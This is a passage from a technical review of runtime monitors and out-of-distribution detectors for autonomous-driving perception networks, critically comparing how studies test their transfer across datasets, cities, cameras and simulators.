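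The new monitor also evaluates ten consecutive frames at a time, because the mAP of a single frame can jump when the view barely changes, which causes needless alarms. It combines features from several backbone layers and predicts which of five equal bands the detector's mAP falls into. The results below are for Faster R-CNN and include, for comparison, a simpler monitor that uses only the last layer.

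| Detector trained on | Monitor trained on | Tested on | Wrong band, several layers | Wrong band, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | KITTI | Waymo | 34% | 37% |
| BDD100K | Waymo | KITTI | 18% | 36% |
| KITTI | BDD100K | Waymo | 35% | 44% |
| KITTI | Waymo | BDD100K | 27% | 37% |

The monitors trained on Waymo data made fewer errors than those tested on it. Waymo may be good training data or a hard test, and these four combinations can't distinguish the two. They also don't measure a transfer gap, since none tests a monitor on the dataset it was trained on. The share of bands predicted correctly also depends on how much the detector's mAP varies. If nearly all the windows in a dataset fall into one band, a monitor that always predicts that band will look accurate.

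The results also contain a small inconsistency. In three of the four combinations, the average error measured in bands is lower than the share of windows placed in the wrong band. That should be impossible, because every wrong prediction is off by at least one band.

*FSNet* (2021) applied cross-dataset testing to segmentation, where a monitor has to find the individual pixels that the network labelled wrongly. It trains the segmentation network and its failure predictor together on Cityscapes and tests them on Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas. Joint training makes it hard to tell which of the two caused a change in the score, as does moving a detector and monitor as a pair.

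### A second test on the same two datasets

*Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) compares several monitors on KITTI and BDD100K. The monitor it proposes keeps the last backbone layer's full activation grids instead of reducing each to three numbers. It sets the weakest values to zero (the lowest 75 per cent for BDD100K and 90 per cent for KITTI) and passes the rest to a second neural network, which predicts whether the frame's mAP is below 0.5. The zeroing step comes from out-of-distribution detection, where it had helped to identify images of unknown objects.

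They compared this pruned version with one that keeps all the values, with the three statistics of Rahman and colleagues, and with the follow-up's combination of layers, adapted to single frames. The ranges below cover both datasets and two detectors, Faster R-CNN and FCOS, which outputs its boxes in one step.

| Monitor | AUROC, same dataset | AUROC, other dataset | Miss rate, same dataset | Miss rate, other dataset |
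|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three statistics | 0.83–0.84 | 0.58–0.66 | 20–43% | 2–86% |
| Pruned grids | 0.77–0.84 | 0.43–0.64 | 11–49% | 0–1% |
| Full grids | 0.76–0.82 | 0.36–0.52 | 24–37% | 0–99.9% |
| Several layers | 0.69–0.76 | 0.33–0.50 | 27–45% | 0–94% |

With FCOS, the pruned monitor missed no failures in the other dataset, but only because it raised an alarm on practically every frame. Its AUROC was 0.50 or lower, which is no better than chance. The monitor with full grids also raised an alarm on practically every frame in some tests, and almost never raised one in others. Only the three statistics still ranked frames better than chance in every test, though their AUROC fell by 0.17 to 0.26.

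Yatbaz and colleagues seem to have swapped the results for the two directions for every monitor except the pruned one, so the individual results need care. In their same-dataset tests on KITTI, all the miss rates are whole multiples of 1/98 for FCOS and 1/107 for Faster R-CNN, so the test set must contain 98 failures for FCOS and 107 for Faster R-CNN. The same fractions appear in the cross-dataset results labelled as tests on BDD100K, so those results probably come from tests on KITTI. A swap would not change the ranges in the table.

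The matching fractions also suggest that the detector was not transferred along with the monitor. A detector trained on BDD100K would probably have failed on far more than 98 or 107 of about 1,500 KITTI frames. It seems that a monitor trained on the errors of a BDD100K detector was tested on a detector trained on KITTI, and vice versa. The network therefore changed along with the location, and a grid that responds to wheels in one network may respond to something else in another.

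This could explain why the results are so much worse than those of Rahman and colleagues. With the same three statistics, Faster R-CNN and a ResNet-50 backbone, their KITTI monitor scored 0.825 on BDD100K. In the tests by Yatbaz and colleagues, the score was 0.66, or 0.59 if the labels are swapped. Detector training and the grouping of object classes may also have differed. The low scores are therefore better evidence about changing both the monitored model and the dataset than about driving the same car in a new city.

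Yatbaz and colleagues ran similar tests with YOLOv8, a faster detector. On the dataset it was trained on, the pruned monitor did better than the three statistics, with AUROCs of 0.92 against 0.90 on KITTI and 0.82 against 0.77 on BDD100K. On the other dataset, it did worse than the statistics in both directions, with 0.54 against 0.67 and 0.52 against 0.53. Choosing between them by holdout score would therefore have favored the one that transferred less well. For mapping models, by contrast, the ranking on the official split stayed largely the same on new streets.

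The definition of failure can change the AUROC almost as much as a new dataset does. With YOLOv8 on KITTI, raising the mAP below which a frame counts as a failure from 0.4 to 0.7 lowered the pruned monitor's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.64. The higher threshold also counts frames where the detector missed only something small or distant, and these failures are harder to recognise. Yatbaz and colleagues point out that a frame can pass a threshold of 0.5 even though the detector missed a cyclist the car might hit. A transfer gap therefore applies only to the definition of failure used to measure it.

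### Two datasets without a transfer test

In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) built monitors for lidar detectors and evaluated them on KITTI and nuScenes, but did not test transfer between the two datasets. They trained a separate monitor for each dataset and paired it with a different detector, PointPillars on KITTI and CenterPoint on nuScenes. They left performance under domain shift to future work.

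On lidar, the three simple statistics were the weakest monitor even without a change of dataset. Their AUROC on KITTI was 0.60, with a false-alarm rate of 85 per cent, while a monitor that used the detector's earliest features reached 0.84. Lidar scans leave most of each grid empty, so averages over a whole grid may carry little information. These results cast doubt on concluding from the camera tests that simple statistics are the safest choice for a new place.

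The two 2026 studies of failure predictors discussed earlier, by Keser and Knoll and by Advani and colleagues, both test within one dataset at a time, though two studies are too few to show how common this is. Keser and Knoll's results for DETR, for instance, don't show how well a monitor for that type of detector would work on a second dataset. The evidence on transfer therefore comes mostly from older detectors.

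### Confidence scores on KITTI and Lyft

Many detectors attach a confidence to each box, and a car could use low confidence as a warning without training a separate failure predictor. In *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020) tested how well such estimates transfer by training several versions of one detector, RetinaNet, on BDD100K and testing them on BDD100K, KITTI and a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft. Some versions also estimated the uncertainty in each box's position, and others combined the outputs of five separately trained networks.

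For cars and people, the standard RetinaNet scored an mAP of 40.6 on BDD100K, 37.1 on KITTI and only 5.3 on Lyft. Scores for the versions with uncertainty estimates fell by similar amounts. The drop on Lyft is so large that differences in labelling may have contributed to it.

Confidence scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. Calibration worsened by a similar amount on both new datasets, although accuracy barely fell on KITTI and collapsed on Lyft. A detector can therefore remain accurate in a new place while its confidence scores become misleading.

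On KITTI, confidence became better at separating correct boxes from false ones, even as its calibration got worse. Feng and colleagues measured this separation by the error rate at the best possible threshold, which fell on KITTI and rose on Lyft. But they found that threshold separately for each test set, using its labels. A car that kept its BDD100K threshold could do worse. Similarly, the KITTI monitor still ranked frames well on BDD100K but probably raised many more false alarms.

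The uncertainty in box positions hardly changed across the three datasets, but Feng and colleagues measured it only on boxes that overlapped the true object by at least 70 per cent. They suggest this selection may explain the stability, since it leaves out the badly placed boxes that a monitor would need to catch. Averaging five networks, which is sometimes expected to help with unfamiliar data, did not substantially improve the uncertainty estimates. Confidence scores of this kind also cannot flag a pedestrian for whom the detector draws no box.

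### Retraining a monitor on the target

In *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues built a monitor designed to work in new places. It cuts out each box that the detector reports and filters out colour and most effects of lighting. A small network then looks for parts such as heads, arms, wheels and licence plates, and uses them to decide whether the box shows a person or a car. The monitor raises an alarm if its answer differs from the detector's. It learned these parts from Broden, a general image dataset with labelled object parts, without seeing any of the detector's errors.

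The colour filter helped with changes in image quality. On Broden images with artificial fog, the network recognised people with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 35 per cent without the filter. Keser and colleagues tested a different task, recognising a detector's mistakes, on KITTI. They used SqueezeDet, a small detector, and counted a box as false if it overlapped the true object too little.

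| Boxes | Training | False boxes caught | Share of alarms that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Broden only | 7% | 96% |
| Cars | Broden, then KITTI errors | 56% | 81% |
| Pedestrians | Broden only | 1% | 83% |
| Pedestrians | Broden, then KITTI errors | 95% | 72% |

Without retraining, the monitor missed 93 per cent of false car boxes and 99 per cent of false pedestrian boxes. It can detect that a box contains no car parts, but it can miss a box shifted half a car's length to the side, because that box still contains wheels and a door. On MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the same monitor caught only 4 per cent of false person boxes and 12 to 13 per cent of false car boxes. Keser and colleagues inspected more than 50 missed boxes that supposedly contained no real object, and found that in most cases the labels were missing or inaccurate, so label errors in a new dataset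 can make a monitor look worse than it is.

Retraining on examples of SqueezeDet's errors turned the monitor into a failure predictor and restored much of its ability to find false boxes. Keser and colleagues call this few-shot adaptation, which usually means learning from a handful of examples, but they used about 3,731 labelled images, half of the available KITTI data. They also split KITTI at random, so the test images probably include near-duplicates of the images used for retraining. The 95 per cent for pedestrians was measured on held-out images from the same dataset used for retraining, so we can infer little from it about how the retrained monitor would do in a third place or how much data it needed. The test also leaves out objects that the detector missed, which this monitor can't find because it looks only at reported boxes.

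Some monitors may need much less data from the new city. If a monitor still ranks frames well, as Rahman and colleagues' KITTI monitor did on BDD100K, engineers could keep it and reset only its threshold. The conformal method described earlier needs 19 labelled failures to do this for an average miss rate of 5 per cent. But resetting the threshold would not be enough for the BDD100K monitor with an AUROC of 0.587 on KITTI. To meet the same target, it would have to raise an alarm on most of the good frames too, so it would need new features or retraining on KITTI failures.

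## Out-of-distribution detectors tested on a second dataset or city

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is harder to score in a new city than a failure predictor. Evaluators can score a failure predictor by checking whether the monitored model was right or wrong on each frame, but for an OOD detector they first have to decide whether an ordinary street in the new city counts as in-distribution.

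In a hypothetical example, a detector trained in Boston flags 900 of 1,000 ordinary frames from Pittsburgh. The model it monitors fails on 100 of the 1,000 frames, including 90 that the detector flagged.

| What the detector should do | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent, because these are normal streets | nothing to miss | 90% |
| Flag every frame, because the city is new | 10% | no familiar frames |
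| Flag the 100 frames where the model fails | 10% | 90% |

The same alarms score badly under one rule and well under another. Under the last rule they are no better than chance, because the detector flags 90 per cent of failures and the same share of successes. Flagging a whole city could still help engineers notice when a car has left the area they approved, but it does not help the car identify unreliable frames.

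### Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas

Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, trained a network to distinguish road scenes from other images. They labelled every pixel of a driving dataset as familiar and every pixel of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million varied photographs, as unfamiliar. The detector gives each pixel a probability of being familiar and runs separately from the segmentation network it is meant to protect.

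| Driving images used for training | Test images | Pixels marked unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Vistas | Cityscapes | 0.01% |
| Cityscapes | Vistas | 93.76% |
| Vistas | Everyday photographs without road users | 99.99% |

Vistas has 18,000 training images from many places and cameras, in varied weather and at different times of day. Cityscapes has 2,975, most of them from German cities. Training on Vistas therefore probably covers streets like those in Cityscapes, whereas training on Cityscapes leaves out most of what Vistas contains. By contrast, the failure predictors of Rahman and colleagues lost more AUROC when trained on the more varied BDD100K and tested on KITTI than when trained on KITTI and tested on BDD100K.

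The Cityscapes detector flags 94 per cent of the Vistas street data as unfamiliar. Whether these are false alarms depends on whether Vistas streets should count as familiar. Bevandić and colleagues count them as familiar and conclude that Cityscapes is unsuitable for training general models of road scenes. They did not report how a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes performs on Vistas, so it is unclear how many of the alarms were justified.

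Some alarms on unfamiliar streets are probably justified. In one study, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes had a mean intersection over union (IoU) of 70.1 per cent on the Cityscapes validation set but only 23.6 per cent on WildDash, a collection of deliberately difficult driving images. IoU is the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The out-of-distribution detector trained on Cityscapes marked every WildDash test image as unfamiliar. That is a reasonable warning about the collection as a whole, but it does not show which images the network segments worse than others.

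### Changed scenery and unknown objects

Bevandić and colleagues tested how well detectors recognize unfamiliar streets and unfamiliar objects on familiar streets. A detector that was good at one could be almost useless at the other.

The detector trained on Vistas had an average precision of 89 per cent on WildDash, where the unfamiliar images were mostly indoor scenes and noise. Its average precision for finding animals in eight real Vistas images was 2.4 per cent. The detector trained on Cityscapes scored 2.3 per cent, as expected, because it flags nearly everything in Vistas as unfamiliar and so can barely distinguish the animals from the rest of the image.

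Another version, trained on road images with ImageNet objects pasted into them, scored 26 per cent on the animals but only 69 per cent on WildDash. Eight images are too few for precise figures, though the gap between 89 and 2.4 per cent is hard to attribute to chance. A high score for recognising a new city is therefore weak evidence that the detector would notice an animal or a fallen load there.

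### Rejecting pixels on four datasets

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) tested a detector against the monitored model's errors. They used three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes: PSPNet, DeepLabv3+ with a MobileNet backbone, and DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet backbone. Each network outputs 19 probabilities for every pixel, one per class.

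For each class, they collected the outputs for up to a million correctly labelled training pixels and computed their mean *μ* and covariance matrix *S*. A new pixel with output *o* gets the Mahalanobis distance for its predicted class,

√[(*o* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*o* − *μ*)],

which is large when the pattern of probabilities is unusual for that class. The monitor rejects pixels above a chosen distance. One weakness follows from the formula: if the network is confidently wrong, its output can look just like that of a correct pixel.

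Henriksson and colleagues define risk as one minus the IoU of the accepted pixels, and rejecting pixels should lower it. Their example requirement is that risk stay at or below 15 per cent while the monitor accepts at least half of the pixels. Each cell below gives the AUROC for separating correct from wrong pixels, followed by the share of pixels accepted at 15 per cent risk.

| Test data | Location | PSPNet | DeepLabv3+ (MobileNet) | DeepLabv3+ (ResNet) |
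|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | Germany | 0.89, 99% | 0.88, 98% | 0.88, 99% |
| KITTI-360 validation | Karlsruhe | 0.76, 86% | 0.72, 46% | 0.79, 93% |
| A2D2 | South-east Germany | 0.64, 0.3% | 0.61, 0.01% | 0.69, 43% |
| BDD100K | United States | 0.63, 0.08% | 0.61, 0.06% | 0.73, 0.6% |
| BDD100K | Israel | 0.61, 0.2% | 0.54, 0.01% | 0.69, 0.07% |

The Cityscapes training and validation sets cover different cities, so the first row is a test in new cities. AUROC there was only 0.03 to 0.04 lower than on the training images, and part of that drop must come from the frames being new rather than the change of city. On the other datasets, AUROC was 0.09 to 0.34 lower than on the validation set.

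Rejecting pixels reduced risk on the harder datasets for the best network, DeepLabv3+ with ResNet. With half of the pixels rejected, risk fell from about 43 to 29 per cent on BDD100K and from 31 to 15.2 per cent on A2D2, just short of the requirement. With PSPNet, risk rose on several datasets as the monitor became stricter, which means the monitor was removing correct pixels faster than wrong ones.

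On Cityscapes, PSPNet had the highest IoU and AUROC of the three networks, but DeepLabv3+ with ResNet beat it on both measures on every other dataset. A team choosing by the Cityscapes result would have picked the weaker combination for the other datasets. The same problem arose with the two YOLOv8 monitors that Yatbaz and colleagues compared.

The detectors may have held up better on KITTI-360 partly because it was recorded in Karlsruhe, close to cities in Cityscapes, and its labelling rules build on those of Cityscapes. Being in Germany can't fully explain the difference, because A2D2 is also German and its cameras also face forward. A2D2 splits some classes more finely, for example by separating cobblestones from ordinary road surface, and Henriksson and colleagues did not merge them. Some correct predictions may therefore have counted as errors, which no detector could have ranked properly.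 BDD100K has the same classes as Cityscapes, so its weaker results must have another cause, perhaps the scenes or the cameras, which don't always face forward.

The acceptance figures are also optimistic. Henriksson and colleagues varied the threshold between the smallest and largest distance found in each test image and averaged the results. They acknowledge that this is infeasible while driving. A threshold fixed on Cityscapes could do considerably worse on KITTI, even if the AUROC of 0.79 is accurate.

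They labelled a dataset in-distribution if some threshold meets the requirement. By that rule, the KITTI validation set is in-distribution for PSPNet and for DeepLabv3+ with ResNet, but out-of-distribution (OOD) for DeepLabv3+ with MobileNet. The label therefore depends on the network as well as the dataset, which makes sense for safety but differs from the usual meaning of OOD.

### Scoring a batch of images

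In *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, on the same images as the segmentation network. The autoencoder should rebuild familiar scenes more accurately than unfamiliar ones. The researchers did not try to judge single images, because even a familiar city occasionally produces an unusual one.

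Peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, measures the quality of each copy. A drop of 6 dB means the typical pixel error has doubled. The monitor uses the earth mover's distance to compare the distribution of these values in a new batch with their distribution in the training data. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one histogram into the other. If every image's score drops by 3 dB, the distance is 3 dB.

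The losses below are measured in points of mean IoU from the network's score on its own training set.

| Trained on | Tested on | Mismatch | Loss in segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Cityscapes validation | 1.31 dB | 14.5 |
| Cityscapes | BDD100K validation | 8.29 dB | 54.5 |
| Cityscapes | KITTI | 9.41 dB | 30.1 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K validation | 0.51 dB | 4.8 |
| BDD100K | Cityscapes validation | 0.74 dB | 9.9 |
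| BDD100K | KITTI | 3.77 dB | 9.7 |

The result depends on which dataset is used for training, as it did for Cityscapes and Vistas. The autoencoder trained on BDD100K scored Cityscapes as close to its training data, while the one trained on Cityscapes scored BDD100K as very far from its own.

Löhdefink and colleagues proposed raising an alarm when a new dataset's mismatch is more than twice that of the source's own validation set. When the source is BDD100K, the limit is 1.02 dB, so KITTI triggers an alarm and Cityscapes does not, even though the segmentation network lost almost the same amount of performance on both. The autoencoder trained on Cityscapes correctly flagged both KITTI and BDD100K, but it ranked KITTI as worse, although segmentation lost far more on BDD100K.

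The study reports rank correlations between mismatch and segmentation loss of 0.6 for training on Cityscapes and 0.8 for training on BDD100K, and calls the relation strong. Each correlation covers five sets of images. One is the training set itself, which comes first in both rankings because its mismatch and loss are zero by definition. A random ordering of the other four would agree at least as well 38 per cent of the time for Cityscapes and 17 per cent of the time for BDD100K. The large mismatches do coincide with large losses for Cityscapes, but the correlations add little to that observation.

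A company could use such a monitor to identify a city that needs more testing before launch, but the monitor can't flag problems in individual frames as a car drives.

### Monitors built on vision foundation models

An autoencoder trained on a few thousand street images may have learned too little to recognise what matters in a new image. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) instead used vision foundation models, which are networks already trained on very large and varied image collections. They include CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, and Grounding DINO, which was trained to find objects described in words.

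The monitor uses the foundation model's image encoder to turn each camera image into a list of 512 to 1,536 numbers. Like the OOD detector of Advani and colleagues, it then fits a probability density to the training data, here Cityscapes, and flags new images that have a low density under it. Neither step uses the monitored model, so the monitor works even when a supplier keeps that model's internals secret.

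The best results mostly came from a normalizing flow. This is a reversible function *g*, built from neural networks, that reshapes the training lists so that they follow a standard normal distribution *N*. The density of a new list *f* is then

*p*(*f*) = *N*(*g*(*f*)) · |det *J*(*f*)|,

where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *g*, and its determinant corrects for how much *g* stretches or squeezes the space around *f*. To keep this easy to compute, each layer of the flow leaves part of the list unchanged and uses it to decide how to scale and shift the rest. The layer is simple to reverse, and the logarithm of its determinant is just the sum of the logarithms of the scaling factors.

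The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that two encoders, each paired with a flow, miss when the threshold accepts 95 per cent of familiar images (a 5 per cent false-alarm rate).

| Unfamiliar images | Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | CLIP (ResNet-50x64) |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 16% | 37% |
| Fog | 8% | 4% |
| Night | 2% | 23% |
| Rain | 35% | 22% |
| Snow | 4% | 3% |
| Indian streets | 0% | 0% |

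Grounding DINO with a flow was strong at detecting a change. On the real obstacles, it had an AUROC of 0.95, while seven established OOD methods built into a segmentation network scored between 0.50 and 0.80.

The Indian images come from the Indian Driving Dataset (IDD), which differs from Cityscapes in objects, traffic, weather and cameras. Keser and colleagues count all the IDD images as unfamiliar and those from the Cityscapes validation cities as familiar. A detector could separate these two groups perfectly without any information about segmentation errors.

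To test whether the monitor flags the frames that a model gets wrong, Keser and colleagues ran three Cityscapes-trained segmentation networks on the Indian images. They then discarded the images that the monitor, Grounding DINO with a flow, rated least like Cityscapes. The segmentation scores are mean IoU in per cent.

| Indian images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
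| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

All three networks did better on the images the monitor rated as more familiar, so its score contains some information about errors. But discarding three quarters of the images raised the networks' scores by only 4 to 6 points, and mean accuracy per class stopped improving for two of the networks once half of the images were gone. The two DeepLabv3+ networks of Henriksson and colleagues scored about 80 on Cityscapes. If these three networks scored anywhere near that on Cityscapes, they did much worse on even the most familiar Indian streets.

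Mean IoU covers a whole set of images, so it doesn't give the miss rate or AUROC for individual failures. Discarding images can also change which objects remain in the test set, which can change the score.

A car using the threshold from the previous table would not have gained even this benefit. With the threshold set for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on Cityscapes, the monitor flags practically every Indian image, so the car would have stopped or handed over control on every street. The filtering experiment worked because it ranked the Indian images against each other, which amounts to resetting the threshold for India.

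### Recognising the camera

Images from different datasets come from different cameras and go through different processing. A detector that separates two datasets perfectly may simply be responding to the traces these differences leave in the images.

To test how recognisable datasets are, Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to name which of 12 image collections a picture came from (*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, 2011). It was right 39 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for guessing. Liu and He repeated the test with modern networks and three much larger collections (*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, 2024) and reached 84.7 per cent, against 33 per cent for guessing. These were general image collections, each meant to be broad.

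Driving datasets are probably easier to tell apart. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019) observe in *Neural Network Generalization* that people can easily distinguish images from KITTI, BDD100K and Cityscapes, largely by colour cast and contrast. BDD100K also distributes its images as compressed JPEGs, while the other two use lossless PNGs, so a detector could respond to compression artefacts unrelated to the road.

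Bevandić and colleagues found direct evidence of this shortcut. They cut ordinary objects out of driving images, pasted them into Cityscapes images and measured how well their detectors found the pasted pixels. The scores are average precision in per cent.

| Origin of the pasted object | Detector trained on Cityscapes | Detector trained on Vistas |
|---|---|---|
| Another Cityscapes image | 2.2 | 2.4 |
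| A Vistas image | 45.5 | 9.1 |

The detector trained on Cityscapes mostly failed to detect objects from other Cityscapes images but often detected objects from Vistas. The Vistas objects may have been larger, which raises the chance level of average precision. That could explain why the other detector's score also rose, but it can hardly explain the Cityscapes detector's rise to 45.5. Bevandić and colleagues attribute this detector's tendency to reject other datasets to the fact that one type of camera took all the Cityscapes images.

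Detecting a different camera can be useful, for example when a company fits a new camera to its cars, because the change can also cause errors in the monitored model. Liu and colleagues simulated cameras with different pixel sizes and image processing, and found that both affected how well a car detector trained on one camera worked on another. The kind of road mattered less in their tests. Within BDD100K, training on highways instead of city streets lowered the detector's average precision on city streets only from 0.69 to 0.67.

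When a company sends the same cars to another city, the camera stays the same. A detector that separated two datasets perfectly by their camera differences could then fail to flag the new streets. Its score on the second dataset would have overstated how well it detects a new place, and would also have provided little information about errors.

The weather tests of the foundation-model monitors avoid much of this problem. The fog, night, rain and snow images come from the ACDC dataset. Keser and colleagues added clear-weather images from ACDC to the familiar images for both training and testing, so recognising the ACDC camera would not have been enough. The comparison with Indian streets has no such control. In the weather tests, the monitors still detected most of the bad-weather images, though they missed 22 to 35 per cent of those with rain, the hardest condition. Grounding DINO detected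 all the images with artificial raindrops on the lens. Keser and colleagues take this as a sign that these monitors respond more to disturbances at the camera than to changes in the scene.

### Tuning on one kind of outlier and testing on another

A detector can also look too good because its designers tuned it on the same kind of unfamiliar data they tested it on. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2019), Shafaei, Schmidt and Little proposed using three datasets instead of two: one for the familiar images, one for the outliers used to tune the detector, and one for the outliers used to test it. On image classification, they found that existing methods had low accuracy under this protocol and were not reliable enough for practical use.

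The protocol suits a move to a new city, since nobody can tune a detector on everything that city will contain. Applying it would make some of the results above less impressive. Bevandić and colleagues used WildDash validation images to decide when to stop training and reported results on WildDash test images. Their highest average precision, 96 per cent, came from a detector that had also trained on those validation images. The detector that had not trained on them scored 89 per cent.

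Keser and colleagues compared 19 encoders and five ways of measuring familiarity, which gives 95 possible monitors. The best monitor for fog, which combined the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP with a mixture of Gaussian distributions, missed 2 per cent of foggy images. It missed 42 per cent of rainy images, while the best monitor for rain missed 14 per cent. An engineer who had only fog to tune on would therefore have picked a monitor that misses three times as much rain as necessary. The gap may be wider for a foreign city, because fog is less like a foreign city than it is like rain in the same dataset.

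### A new city with the same sensors

In the studies above, only the comparison between the training and validation cities of Cityscapes changes the city while keeping the dataset and labelling rules the same. The OOD scores changed little between these cities. AUROC for pixel errors fell by at most 0.04 in Henriksson and colleagues' tests, and the autoencoder's mismatch was 1.31 dB, compared with more than 8 dB on other datasets. This is evidence that a detector can carry over to a similar German city.

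The segmentation network scored 14.5 points lower on those same validation cities than on the training images. Much of this drop may be ordinary overfitting to the training images. The autoencoder monitor could not have warned about it, because Löhdefink and colleagues set the alarm limit at twice the mismatch found in the validation cities, so those cities count as familiar. Keser and colleagues also used these cities to define the 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

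Engineers could test whether a detector carries over to a new city by training it on Boston drives from nuScenes, setting its threshold on other Boston drives and then running it on Singapore drives recorded with the same sensors. Singapore's streets differ far more from Boston's than one German city's do from another's, and the planners discussed earlier performed clearly worse there. The test should report how many Singapore frames raise an alarm and, separately, whether those are the frames where the monitored model fails. If nearly all frames raise an alarm, the engineers also need the AUROC within Singapore to see whether a new threshold would help.

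None of the detectors in this section used lidar, so their results don't show how well a lidar detector would transfer. The sensor shortcut could be at least as strong with lidar, because scanners differ in the number and spacing of their beams, and a detector could learn that pattern instead of the street. Repeating the Boston and Singapore test on the lidar scans would remove this difference between scanners.

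## Tests between simulated and real driving

A failure predictor needs examples of the monitored model's failures, which are rare on real roads and dangerous to provoke. In a simulator, engineers can add darkness, rain or snow until the car leaves the road, then start again. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) collected 765 labelled collisions and road departures this way. The simulator also provides the exact position of every vehicle, so nobody has to draw boxes around them by hand.

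However, a monitor trained in simulation learns from artificial images, and from failures that may differ from those on the road. Rendered images probably differ from photographs more than photographs from two cameras differ from each other. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector may therefore be even more likely to respond to the type of image instead of the street scene it shows.

### What a simulated dataset leaves out

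Qiao, Cao and Liu (2025) built *nuCarla*, a simulated dataset in the nuScenes format with 1,000 scenes from the CARLA simulator. The simulated car has six cameras arranged like those on the nuScenes car. The scenes are not copies of real ones. All road users are moving, whereas many in nuScenes are stationary. CARLA has no trailers or construction vehicles, and Qiao and colleagues found no consistent way to place barriers and traffic cones.

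Some parked vehicles in CARLA's maps are part of the scenery, so the simulator has no label for them, and a detector would have lost points for correctly finding one. Qiao and colleagues removed these vehicles from the maps. They also left out labels for objects hidden from every camera.

Detectors performed better on the simulated streets. BEVFormer, which combines the six camera images into a top-down view, had an average precision of 0.79 for cars and 0.87 for bicycles in nuCarla, compared with 0.62 and 0.40 in nuScenes. Training a failure predictor on nuCarla would therefore give it relatively few examples of the bicycle errors it would have to recognise on real roads.

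Qiao and colleagues also tested four detectors on two CARLA maps that supplied no training scenes. The scores are mean average precision.

| Detector | New scenes on the training maps | Two new maps | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 0.813 | 0.579 | 29% |
| PETR | 0.745 | 0.514 | 31% |
| BEVDet | 0.811 | 0.560 | 31% |
| FastBEV | 0.777 | 0.509 | 34% |

The detectors' scores fell by about 30 per cent even though the graphics, cameras and labelling rules stayed the same. Part of the loss probably comes from harder maps, since one is a dense city and the other an open test site with many road users in view. A study that moves from a simulator to the road therefore needs a control in new simulated towns. Without one, researchers may blame the simulator for a loss that new streets would have caused anyway.

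The new maps also changed the mix of errors. FastBEV's average error in estimating which way an object faces rose almost fivefold, while PETR's rose less than threefold.

### SelfOracle and its fitted threshold

SelfOracle, which Stocco, Weiss and colleagues developed in 2019, is an early example of a monitor tested in a simulator. It is an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector for networks that steer a car from camera images, and it is trained only on ordinary driving.

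Like the monitor of Löhdefink and colleagues, SelfOracle checks how well an autoencoder rebuilds each image. For an image with *N* pixel values *x*ᵢ and a rebuilt copy with values *x*′ᵢ, the score is the reconstruction error

*e* = (1/*N*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)².

Some versions predict the current frame from the preceding ones instead of copying it. SelfOracle also tracks how the error changes over time so it can raise an alarm before the car leaves the road.

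To set the threshold without needing examples of failure, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to the errors from ordinary driving. They reason that if each pixel's error is roughly normal, the sum of the squared errors roughly follows a gamma distribution. The engineer then chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as one frame in a thousand, and reads the threshold off the fitted curve.

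The chosen false-alarm rate holds only while ordinary frames keep producing the same distribution of errors. If these errors follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a threshold of 1.73 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. A noisier camera on a real car that made every error 50 per cent larger would raise that rate to about 21 per cent, even if the car drove perfectly.

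In 72 runs of Udacity's driving simulator, SelfOracle predicted 77 per cent of the collisions and road departures, up to six seconds in advance. Its false-alarm rate was 1 per cent in ordinary conditions. Its area under the precision-recall curve was about twice that of DeepRoad, an earlier method for checking input images.

This test suited an OOD detector, because the changes in light and weather that caused the failures also made the images unfamiliar. A sunny street in a new city could look just as unfamiliar without causing any failure. The 1 per cent false-alarm rate applies only to conditions like those in training, so it doesn't show how often SelfOracle would stop a car that was driving well in rain.

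Later work in the same simulator partly addresses this. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses the steering network's own uncertainty as a warning. Its test data include 21 laps in severe weather or light, 30 laps in milder rain, fog or snow, and a set of steering networks with deliberately introduced faults. These networks can fail without any change in the weather, so they better test whether a monitor recognises failures rather than bad weather.

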